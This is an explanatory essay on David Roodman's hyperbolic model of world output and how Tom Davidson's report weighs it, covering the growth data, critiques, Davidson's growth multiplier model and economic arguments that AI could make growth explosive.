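# Roodman's hyperbolic growth model in Tom Davidson's report "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"

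## What the report asks, and the curve that reaches infinity in 2047

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) is a report on whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so he was asking about a tenfold speed-up. He started from a curve that his colleague David Roodman had fitted to 12,000 years of world output. Extended forward, the curve rises to infinity around 2047. Davidson does not use it as a forecast, but in much of the report he argues about when the mechanism behind it works and when it fails.

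The question came out of a forecast about AI. Open Philanthropy spends part of its money on reducing risks from advanced AI, and how much it should spend depends partly on how soon such AI arrives. Ajeya Cotra, another colleague, had drafted a forecast that defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20–30% a year. She put the probability at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Those probabilities are high for what Davidson called an "extraordinary claim", and her definition meant that economics could be used to check them. If growth stayed at about 3% a year until 2100, there could be no AI of Cotra's kind this century, so Davidson looked for strong grounds to expect that. He concluded that there are none in economics, which is a much weaker claim than predicting explosive growth.

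Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because the money people spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income, as Davidson explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a post for general readers. He defines explosive growth as GWP growing by more than 30% a year. The world economy now doubles every 20–30 years, and at 30% growth it would double every two or three. Britain and the United States took 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Davidson adds that explosive growth would not necessarily be good for people or the planet.

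### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. If its first doubling takes 100 years, every later doubling also takes 100 years.

Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third about 33, and the nth 100/n. The growth rate rises without limit, but output is still finite at every date because the doubling times add up to infinity.

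Now suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before: 100 years, 50, 25, 12.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 200 years in total, so output goes to infinity at the end of that period. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic.

In 1960, decades before Roodman, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population. They calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, evidently giving the exact date as a joke. World population has since fallen below that curve, because its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

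### Roodman's data and equation

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, wanted an outside view of growth, meaning a forecast based on past data without a theory of what caused the pattern. He contrasted it with the usual expectation that, this century, population growth will slow or stop, poorer countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

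His preferred series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first entry is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence in 1990 dollars. Some of his figures appear below, with compound average growth rates calculated from them.

| Year | People (millions) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 1.6 | – |
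| 1 CE | 168 | 78.4 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 741 | 0.31% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 73,640 | 3.9% |

The early data are rough. Most of the ancient population figures come from an atlas whose compilers wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman filled gaps between the income estimates for dates before 1500 by assuming that income per person moved with population. His series therefore shows world income per person dipping after the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose. To account for the uncertainty, he gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

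To these data he fitted a rule in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy grows. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. At that value, every doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. The rule also has a basis in theory, since Roodman derives it by simplifying standard growth models in which output feeds back into every input.

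Solving the equation for any B above zero gives a power law, a curve in which output depends on a power of the time remaining:

Y = C / (T − t)^k

Here t is the current year, T is the year of infinite output, C is a constant, and k equals 1/B, or about 1.81. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and Y grows without limit. Each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before it.

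Two published points are enough to check the exponent, though the arithmetic here is not Roodman's. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), his plain-language account of the work, puts output on the curve at $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and at $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Cutting the remaining time by a factor of ten multiplies output by about 61, so 10^k is about 61 and the exponent k is about 1.8. The growth rate on a curve of this form is k divided by the years remaining, or 1.8/(2047 − t) in year t. For 2019 that is 1.8/28, or 6–7%. Actual growth in 2019 was about 3%, and this gap matters a good deal to how far Davidson trusts the curve.

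History is not as smooth as a power law, and Roodman's full model has two further terms:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the rule above, written as the change in output over an instant dt. The second, with δ, is a constant drift, which Roodman estimates to be slightly negative, meaning that productive capacity slowly decays. The third is a random shock, where dW is a tiny random step up or down and σ sets the scale of the shocks, which get larger as the economy grows. The effects of a shock persist, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly afterwards. In one of Roodman's simulated histories output explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not done so by 5000 CE.

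He had hoped that the randomness would make infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty, but starting from the output of 2019, the fitted model gives only about one chance in 10^69 that output never explodes.

Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, which is an impressive fit for a model with four parameters. The model does worse on a harder test, in which Roodman refitted it using only the data before a given date and then simulated the next step. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of these simulations, and output since 1990 has been at the low end. The industrial revolution looks more like a break with the past than random variation around the model's curve.

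The date at which the curve reaches infinity also depends on the choice of data. The 2047 estimate uses one observation per decade after 1950, and using yearly observations instead gives 2073. Adding three much older data points, the earliest from 1 million BCE, changes these dates to 2041 and 2060 respectively. Roodman "mildly" prefers the version that gives 2047, partly because it begins after the evolution of language, which changed how ideas spread, and partly because yearly data may mix short-term ups and downs into the long-term trend. Errors in the ancient figures matter less. Shrinking the oldest by a factor of about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moved the date to 2050, while inflating them in the same way moved it to 2043.

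### 2047 and 2043

In Roodman's model, 2047 is the median date at which output becomes infinite. It is easily confused with 2043, the median for the first year in which GWP grows by more than 30%, a much less extreme outcome. Davidson himself used the model to estimate the 2043 date, and he gives an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Roodman's 95% range for 2047 is plus or minus 16 years, or 2031 to 2063. It ends sooner than Davidson's 80% range for the earlier event because it is the margin of error on the median. Davidson's range is for the year in which the event happens, and a run of bad luck in the simulated history can push that year well past the median.

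Without shocks, the curve crosses 30% a little earlier, in 2041, six years before it reaches infinity, when the formula above, 1.8/(2047 − t), equals 0.3. Davidson notes that many other simple curves fitted to the same data also give explosive growth within a few decades. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so almost any curve that continues the pattern reaches 30% soon.

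### Whether an impossible prediction discredits the model

Output cannot be infinite, so it is natural to distrust a model in which it becomes infinite. Roodman repeats a joke by Robert Solow, the economist who developed the standard model of steady growth. Solow said that plenty of quantities will eventually pass every limit, but that claiming one will do so "before Christmas" is another matter.

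This is one of the objections Davidson ultimately finds unconvincing. He replies that economists build growth models for a limited range of conditions, and that a model can be informative within that range even if it breaks down outside it. He also points to models in which the growth rate rises without limit, passing 30%, while output stays finite at every date, as in the series of 100, 50, 33 and 25 years above.

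His first reply works only if 30% growth lies inside the range. On Roodman's curve, output in 2041 would be about $1.25 quadrillion (again by the formula above), about seventeen times its 2019 level. That figure is finite, so the impossibility of infinite output does not rule it out. The curve cannot show whether a real economy could get there.

Among the things Roodman finds missing from the equations is the time it takes people to adopt inventions. Calculus treats innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps, each of which spreads through the world instantly. He suggests that this approximation may be good enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. Allowing for delays removes the infinity, but output still becomes very large. He thinks AI is the most likely way for output to grow that much.

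Physical resources are a harder limit, since the economy runs on energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Roodman tested their effect on the model by simulating an economy with five inputs: technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources. In his first run, he held the stock of resources fixed, and output exploded. He then changed two numbers so that resources regrew by 0.1% a year and production consumed them. The slow regrowth made the take-off come about a thousand years earlier, but the booming economy then consumed resources much faster than they could recover, and output fell to zero.

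Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, not least because people in the simulation never change their behaviour as the resources run out. But it still shows that a model can reproduce the acceleration of the past without ending in infinity, so the infinities in simpler versions are no reason to reject the whole family of models. Roodman takes those infinities as a sign of instability. In a system whose growth rate rises with its size, small differences compound, and he thinks world output might one day "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between".

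## How much weight Davidson gives to the curve

Davidson had to reconcile Roodman's curve with another long record, income per person in the richest and most technologically advanced countries, which economists call the frontier. The United States usually represents the frontier, and its income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870 without speeding up.

Davidson bases what he calls the standard story on this second record. In this story, frontier income per person keeps growing at about 2% a year until 2100, and GWP grows slightly faster because population rises and poorer countries catch up. He applies the label to anything from a marked slowdown to growth of 4% a year. The explosive growth story relies instead on GWP since 10,000 BCE, and in it the earlier acceleration raises growth above 30% a year before 2100.

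Someone who trusts neither explanation accepts the ignorance story. Growth has risen enormously and nobody is sure why, so it would be rash either to count on another rise or to rule one out. Davidson takes this position when he judges by the two records alone, without a theory to explain them. For the near future he leans towards the standard story, because its data are recent and good. The further ahead he looks, the more weight he gives to the longer record.

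### The expert survey

Most of the forecasts behind the standard story are weak evidence for or against explosive growth. The projections to 2100 that Davidson found rely on data from after 1900, and they typically assume a steady long-run growth rate at the frontier. Such a model cannot produce an ever-rising growth rate, whatever happened before 1900. Experts can at least consider a break with the past, so Davidson gives more weight to a 2018 expert survey by Christensen and colleagues.

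Peers nominated the experts, who each gave a range for the average yearly growth of world income per person up to 2100. Their combined forecast had a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12%. No expert gave more than a 10% chance that the average would exceed 6%. Each could still have given explosive growth a 9% chance, but their answers fit a bell curve on which the chance is far below 1%.

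Asking about average growth over the century is an imperfect way to find out whether experts expect explosive growth, because a late explosion might not make the average startling. Seventy years at 2% followed by ten at 30%, for example, would average only about 5% (this arithmetic is not Davidson's). But even 5% is more than two and a half standard deviations above the experts' mean.

Davidson has three caveats of his own:

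- The respondents were not specialists in forecasts this long. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant having studied the topic without being an expert.
- The survey showed them growth rates for 1900–2000 and nothing about the earlier acceleration, or about anything that might restart it, such as AI.
- It did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance.

Davidson still calls the survey the standard story's most compelling evidence against explosive growth. That seems fair, although without the experts' reasons it is hard to know how much they were extrapolating from twentieth-century growth.

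### Davidson's verdict on the long-run models

A more direct objection is that 30% growth is absurdly far outside experience. Even China, while catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than 10%. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before, since world growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were each higher than any earlier rate. This reply works against ruling out 30% solely because it is unprecedented. But it gives no positive reason to expect 30%, and two tenfold rises are weak evidence that a third will follow.

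Davidson calls models such as Roodman's, which extend the old acceleration into the future, long-run explosive models. He concludes that they give no reason, beyond the data themselves, to expect growth to accelerate this century. The models assume that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in developed countries around 1880, so he writes that "we should not trust these models by default". But if AI can replace human workers, the assumption could hold again, and the prediction of accelerating growth would become credible.

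Davidson's case depends on the curve having described past growth for roughly the right reason, not on the curve continuing by itself. The evidence about that reason is mixed.

### How well the curve fits

In Roodman's step-by-step test of the model, output was surprisingly high from 1820 to 1913 and low from 1990 onwards. The figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 all lie between the 20th and 30th percentiles. One such result would be unremarkable, but the high and low results come in runs. Roodman points out that if the model were right, the results would scatter evenly, with no connection between one date and the next.

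Davidson considers the recent shortfall only a moderate reason to distrust the curve. He compares it with earlier pauses, such as the one between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, when growth was slower than in the preceding thousand years. Growth later picked up again. That pause lasted far longer than the present one, which he dates from 1970, but the economy grew by a factor of only 1.7 during it, compared with 5.4 since 1970. In Roodman's model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, not the date, so how much the economy grows during a pause is more relevant than how long the pause lasts. By that measure the present pause is unusually large, which Davidson takes as weak evidence of a systematic cause.

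The evidence from frontier countries looks worse for the model. Their growth has not accelerated for about 120 years, while their output rose 10 to 15 times. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 was below the median prediction. Frontier countries also spent a growing share of their income on research over this period, which should have helped growth accelerate. A defender of the curve can reply that the frontier advances in spurts and that catch-up growth in poorer countries fills the gaps between them. Davidson thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if such uneven progress added up to a smooth curve for the world, so this defence weakens the case for the curve's precise dates.

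Davidson accepts that the ancient data are so poor that true growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE. He refitted Roodman's model without the oldest figures to see how much the forecast depends on them.

| Data begin in | 10,000 BCE | 1 CE | 1000 | 1300 | 1600 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median first year of explosive growth | 2043 | 2051 | 2091 | 2098 | 2171 | 2213 |

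The model still predicts explosive growth by 2100 when the data from before 1300 is removed, but not when everything before 1600 is removed. The later predicted dates are unreliable, because the model fits the shortest series badly and small changes could move the dates by decades. Removing early data is also a weaker test than it looks. As Davidson says, the model will predict an eventual explosion from any series in which growth rose on average, and every series in the table includes at least part of the industrial revolution.

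Roodman also fitted the model to a series that starts a million years ago, which raises a different problem. Starting from that date, the model gives a 98% chance that civilisation eventually collapses, most likely within the first few hundred thousand years. Davidson does not find this very damaging. He would not expect the same equation to hold that far back, because ideas could not spread easily before language and people could not accumulate much capital before they settled down. That is reasonable, but it implies that the rules of growth have changed at least once, and they may have changed again around 1700.

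### Garfinkel's single step

Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, thinks they probably did. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) looks for evidence that growth had been accelerating along a hyperbola since farming began, and finds very little. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel sees almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend, and a one-off transition explains the data at least as well. In Davidson's description of this rival view, growth rose in a single slow step from about 1500 to 1900.

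Much of Garfinkel's case is about where the population data come from. As far as Garfinkel can tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper on hyperbolic growth go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. When Garfinkel assumed the population figures up to 1700 were accurate and fitted an equation of the same form as Roodman's, the exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean steady exponential growth, so we can't tell from these figures whether growth was accelerating.

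He also thinks a step fits better with what historians know. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the industrial revolution. China had perhaps 30 times as many people and made hardly any technological progress in the same period, which is odd if larger populations speed up invention. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants that people or their animals ate or burned, which put a soft ceiling on production.

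In the discussion below the essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested an exponent of 1, where the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Any exponent above zero eventually leads to infinity, so rejecting 1 does not settle whether growth is hyperbolic. Garfinkel called this a valid criticism. Roodman acknowledged that growth may be best understood as a series of episodes.

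Davidson tested the idea by fitting Roodman's model separately to the data before 1600 and after 1800. Growth accelerated in both periods, which he counts as some evidence against a single step. But B, the exponent in Roodman's equation, is 0.55 for the whole series, 0.18 before 1600 and 0.03 after 1800. A doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half when B is 0.55, by about 13% when it is 0.18 and by about 2% when it is 0.03. With the data before 1600 alone, the median date for explosive growth is 2951. Most of the steepness that brings the date forward to the 2040s therefore comes from joining the two periods across the industrial revolution. These estimates support Garfinkel's view more than Davidson's discussion suggests, though they are still consistent with the judgement in a Cold Takes blog post, *A note on historical economic growth*, that acceleration is a "reasonable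 (though ambiguous) fit".

Davidson's main reply holds even if the step view is right. Someone who believes in steps still has to explain why they happened in the past and why there will be no more. People in 1600 could not have imagined the coming factories, but they would have been wrong to conclude from this that growth could not rise. Davidson concludes that the step view leads to the ignorance story rather than the standard one. Garfinkel largely agrees. Growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, and he thinks a simple outside view would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That estimate isn't tied to any period, so it is little help in judging the chance of a jump this century.

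### The population curve and the doomsday of 2026

A similar curve can be tested against world population. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended that hyperbola to 13 November 2026, choosing von Foerster's birthday as the day.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined von Foerster's curve with data up to 2023. He found that a hyperbola describes world population well, but only from about 1700 to 2000. If extended, this hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve, which was close to exponential until about 3000 BCE and then gently accelerated. The speed of growth quadrupled around 1693, which Yakovenko attributes to the industrial revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels.

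The slower curve would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Davidson's fit to output before 1600 put explosive growth in 2951. Two different methods therefore suggest that the pre-industrial acceleration, if real, would have taken about another thousand years to become dramatic. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of ancient population.

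Since 2000, world population has fallen below the hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. The year of that peak deserves little trust, because his formula puts it at exactly the date when the hyperbola goes to infinity. The hyperbola's failure is more instructive, because it had matched population for three centuries and then broke down within a few decades of that date.

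Roodman's curve is now about as close to its own end point. By the formula given earlier, world output should be growing by about 8.6% a year in 2026 and total roughly $130 trillion in 1990 dollars. To reach that total from its actual 2019 level, output would have had to grow by about 8.5% a year. Davidson puts actual growth over the two decades before his report at about 3.5% a year, and at that pace output would reach only about $94 trillion in 2026.

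### The growth multiplier model

Roodman's model was already predicting growth above the actual rate when Davidson wrote. Its median prediction for 2020 was 7.1%, because it treats each period's luck as independent of the last. It therefore treats slow growth since 1970 as a run of bad luck and predicts an immediate return to the long-run trend. Davidson built the growth multiplier model to avoid this sudden return. His model keeps the idea that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, but starts from the world's actual growth rate.

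The method is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Divide history into periods in which GWP doubled. The last two are 1977–2000 and 2000–2019.
2. Work out the average growth rate in each period, and divide it by the rate in the period before. Growth in 2000–2019 was 1.19 times as fast as in 1977–2000, so 1.19 is one of the "growth multipliers".
3. Start from the latest growth rate, about 4%, and multiply it by a multiplier drawn at random from the historical list.
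4. Calculate how long GWP takes to double at the new rate, move forward to that date, and draw again.

In the run below, the first draw is Davidson's own example and the others are only illustrative.

| Period begins | Multiplier drawn | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.25 | 5.0% | 14 |
| 2033 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 10 |
| 2043 | 0.8 | 6.0% | 12 |
| 2055 | 2.0 | 12.0% | 6 |
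| 2061 | 1.6 | 19.2% | 4 |
| 2065 | 1.6 | 30.7% | 3 |

In this run, explosive growth begins in 2065. Other runs give other dates, and many runs together give a probability for each year. Most runs eventually reach explosive growth because the growth rate has historically risen by about 40% on average with each doubling of GWP.

Davidson's preferred version uses periods in which GWP grows by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2, and it draws older multipliers less often, since ancient growth may have little bearing on the present. An observation from 1820 has about half the weight of one from 2000, and an observation from 3000 BCE about a quarter. Every multiplier drawn also goes back into the list as if it were new data, so a run that begins with slow growth becomes more likely to stay slow.

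Without the discount on old data, the median date for explosive growth is 2082 (2084 in one of Davidson's tables), about 40 years later than in Roodman's model. With the discount, the median is 2093, with a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 70% chance by 2200, and a 15% chance that it never comes. Davidson does not take the precise numbers seriously, and some of them depend heavily on his choices. If he draws multipliers without replacement, the chance that explosive growth never comes falls from 15% to zero, while the median moves by only three years. A much steeper discount can push the median into the next century or beyond, but he considers that unreasonable for a forecast this long, because the result would then depend almost entirely on the last 50 years.

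Davidson prefers this model to Roodman's as an outside view, because Roodman's forecast begins with 7% growth and so is wrong from the first year. He admits that the theory behind this model is weaker, and he thinks the model overcorrects. A single slow period lowers growth in every later period by the same proportion, whereas he would expect some return to the longer trend. The best model would lie somewhere between the two, but he did not build one.

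2093 is not Davidson's own forecast either. Neither model accounts for more output no longer leading to more people. If AI becomes a very good substitute for human workers, Davidson is inclined to trust projections somewhere between Roodman's and his own. If it does not, he would favor the standard story.

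## How population growth once sped up the economy, and how AI could do the same

So much depends on AI because of how Davidson explains the old acceleration. An input to production is accumulable if it increases when output increases. Machines are accumulable, since a bigger economy can build more of them, and land is not. Davidson's argument has four premises:

1. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so doubling the number of workers, machines and ideas more than doubles output.
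2. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, and more people had more ideas.
3. After that, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people.
4. An economy can use its output to build AI that replaces workers, which would make labor accumulable again.

If all four claims are true, growth should have accelerated until around the end of the nineteenth century and then stopped accelerating, and it should accelerate again if AI of this kind arrives.

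### Why shared ideas speed up growth

A second factory needs its own workers and machines, but it can use the same designs as the first. An economy can therefore double its output by doubling its workers and machines, without new ideas. If its ideas also improve, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns.

Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital (machines and buildings), skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so over the next generation each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. All four inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. The table below extends his arithmetic in its last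 row and last column.

| Generations | Units of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

If technology never improves, growth is only exponential. Growth doesn't accelerate in Solow's standard model because the growth rates of technology and labor are fixed, regardless of output. Roodman finds this implausible for technology, because societies generally spend more on research as they get richer.

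The example leaves out two things that slow real economies down. It has no land, and a unit of investment always adds a unit of technology, no matter how much technology the economy already has.

### Evidence from isolated societies

When food was scarce, more output could feed more people. It is harder to show that larger populations in turn made faster technological progress. Comparing modern countries does not help, because they share inventions. Davidson quotes the economist Charles Jones's example of Belgium, whose growth does not come mainly from ideas that Belgians had.

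Kremer therefore looked at five regions that had no contact with one another from about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 CE exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120.

Differences in natural environment are a bigger worry than luck. Davidson concedes in a footnote that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which could by itself explain why Australia fell behind. A richer environment may also have supported a larger early population and faster early progress. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, and Davidson lists Kremer's argument among the topics that need more research.

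Garfinkel sees little sign of steady acceleration before the industrial revolution, and he also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth in that period. He suggests that the loop between people and ideas may have become important only around the industrial revolution, when enough people were working on new ideas. That would undermine the use of ancient data as evidence, but it would weaken the argument about AI much less, because that argument only needs the loop to work in a large modern economy.

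### What changed around 1880

Since the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that came with rising incomes, extra output in developed countries has made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. The timing fits, since frontier growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, but other things changed too. To see whether the loss of the population link would have been enough, Davidson uses a simplified version of Roodman's model:

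Y = A × K^α × L^β × W^(1−α−β)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is labor and W is a fixed amount of land. The exponents measure how much each input matters. If α is 0.4, for example, doubling capital alone raises output by 32%. Leaving aside the gradual loss of old technology, new technology arrives according to a second equation:

dA/dt = s × Y × A^φ

The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, and φ (phi) determines how much that research adds to technology. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. If φ is −3, the same research budget adds only an eighth as much once the level of technology has doubled. Technology then needs sixteen times as much research to keep growing at the same percentage rate, because the required gain has also doubled.

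Growth accelerates if the exponents of the accumulable inputs other than technology add up to more than −φ/(1 − φ). When φ is −3, this threshold is 0.75. Davidson's exponents for capital and labor add up to 0.9, which exceeds the threshold, but the exponent for capital alone is only 0.4.

The condition is easier to understand by following a doubling of output through the two equations, a calculation that is not in Davidson's report. Doubled investment can support twice as much capital and labor but only 19% more technology, because doubling technology would need sixteen times the research. Those increases would raise output by a factor of 2.2, more than the original doubling, so growth speeds up. If only capital and technology respond, the factor is 1.6, which is too little for growth to sustain itself, so growth settles at a pace set by population growth.

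Three estimates of φ give the following results.

| Period | Accumulable inputs besides technology | Sum of exponents | φ = −3 (threshold 0.75) | φ = −1.3 (threshold 0.57) | φ = 0.2 (threshold −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | Capital and people | 0.9 | Accelerates | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| Since 1880 | Capital | 0.4 | Steady | Steady | Accelerates |
| With AI workers | Capital and AI | 0.9 | Accelerates | Accelerates | Accelerates |

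The most cautious estimate, −3, comes from Roodman's reanalysis of data from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured how much research it took to keep American productivity growing.

The last column is a problem for Davidson, as he acknowledges. When Roodman estimated φ from data going back to 10,000 BCE, he got 0.2. At that value, growth should accelerate whether or not output affects population, so the demographic transition would not have stopped the acceleration. The close fit of Roodman's curve therefore does not show that the transition ended it.

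Davidson replies that 120 years without acceleration at the frontier are strong evidence that φ is now lower than 0.2. Roodman's method gives −1.3 when the data start in 1000 CE, and at that value the loss of the population link is enough to explain the lack of acceleration. Davidson also suspects that the 0.2 figure partly reflects one-off changes, such as better institutions for research and business, which would make ideas look easier to find than they were.

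This reply only partly defends the argument. A series that starts in 1000 gives more weight to the recent slowdown, so the lower φ may partly reflect the slowdown that Davidson wants to explain. If φ did fall from 0.2 to well below zero, the table suggests that this fall and the demographic transition were both needed to end the acceleration.

The demographic transition has a clearer role in models where research depends on the number of researchers rather than on spending. Jones found that a φ of 0.5 best fitted the last 10,000 years, whereas data from Bloom and his colleagues give −2.1 for the twentieth century. According to Davidson, for φ anywhere in that range, growth in these models accelerates if population responds to output and is steady if it does not. With a φ of −2.1, however, growth in Kremer's model accelerates only if land's share of output is below about 32%, which is just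 under Kremer's high-end estimate of a third. Davidson still considers the demographic transition the crucial factor, but accepts that it is reasonable to be unsure.

### AI as a new supply of workers

Davidson imagines Google announcing AI robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Total labor would then be human workers plus robots. The economy could use its output to build more robots, just as it builds factories, and the robots would produce both goods and new ideas. This restores the loop that existed before 1880, with robots in place of children, and brings the sum of the exponents back to 0.9.

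The comparison with population may understate how fast the AI feedback loop could run, because factories could add AI workers much faster than human populations grow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that human populations grow by a few percent a year at most, which in standard theory keeps long-run output growth at a similar level.

How much faster the economy would grow depends on the cost of AI workers. Davidson's condition leaves this out, so it can show that growth would accelerate, but not that it would reach 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the speed with a model in which technology does not improve. They estimate that the computing hardware for an AI that does one person's work would cost about $15,000, based on an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, the economy would grow by more than 30%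 a year if it saved and invested about 20% of its income, which Western countries have done in the past. At $60,000 per AI worker, by their formula, it would have to save more than half its income to grow that fast. The $15,000 figure also assumes that the AI's software is as efficient as the brain.

### Whether research gets harder too quickly

Work by Bloom and his colleagues suggests an objection. American research effort has grown enormously without speeding up productivity growth, so perhaps even a huge number of AI researchers would not speed it up much. At a φ of −2.1, each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed to maintain the same growth rate by about 8.6.

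Davidson answers that his models already include this. Research effort used to grow at a roughly steady rate, but if AI can do the work, higher output pays for more AI researchers, whose number can grow at an accelerating rate. Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same conclusion with their own model, in which growth accelerates if the exponent on capital, including AI, is above 0.68. Economists usually assume that this exponent would be about 1 if machines could do all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu also use the estimate from Bloom and his colleagues, so their agreement with Davidson is not independent evidence about research.

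More recent work looks at a narrower loop, in which AI does research on AI. The central quantity is the return to research, where a return of 1 means that doubling all the research done so far, after allowing for duplicated effort, doubles the level of AI technology. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with other inputs held fixed, growth accelerates if the return is above 1, settles at a constant rate if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use a return of 0.32 for American productivity as a whole.

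Returns in computing look higher. Davidson's report gives estimates for φ of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. In simple models, any φ above zero corresponds to a return above 1. But AI researchers have already used up some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out how to measure the return by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency (how much AI systems achieve with a given amount of computing) with growth in research effort. By one recent estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year, or about 3.3 doublings. Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, or 1 to 1.6 doublings. Measured against staff alone, the return would be between about 2 and 3.3. This is a rough calculation, because research effort also includes the computing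 power used for experiments. If that computing power grew faster than staff, the return would be lower.

Such estimates may also be too high because they come from years in which computing power grew very rapidly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from better software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that returns would be lower if computing power grew slowly or not at all. It also says the estimates could be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

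Another doubt is whether there would be enough separate tasks for a million researchers to work on at once. Standard models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) calls this implausible for the numbers of researchers that automation would make possible. Its author still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

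Growth can become explosive even if research in one field has low returns, because progress in other fields can make that research more productive. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated along with 5% of the work in other sectors. Like Roodman's 2047 date, this result is best read as a sign of very strong feedback in the model rather than a forecast of timing.

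### AI as capital

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI as capital instead of as a worker. Today, adding capital without adding workers soon stops being useful. For example, a company that keeps buying laptops eventually has more than its staff can use. AI could do the work of both the laptop and the person using it.

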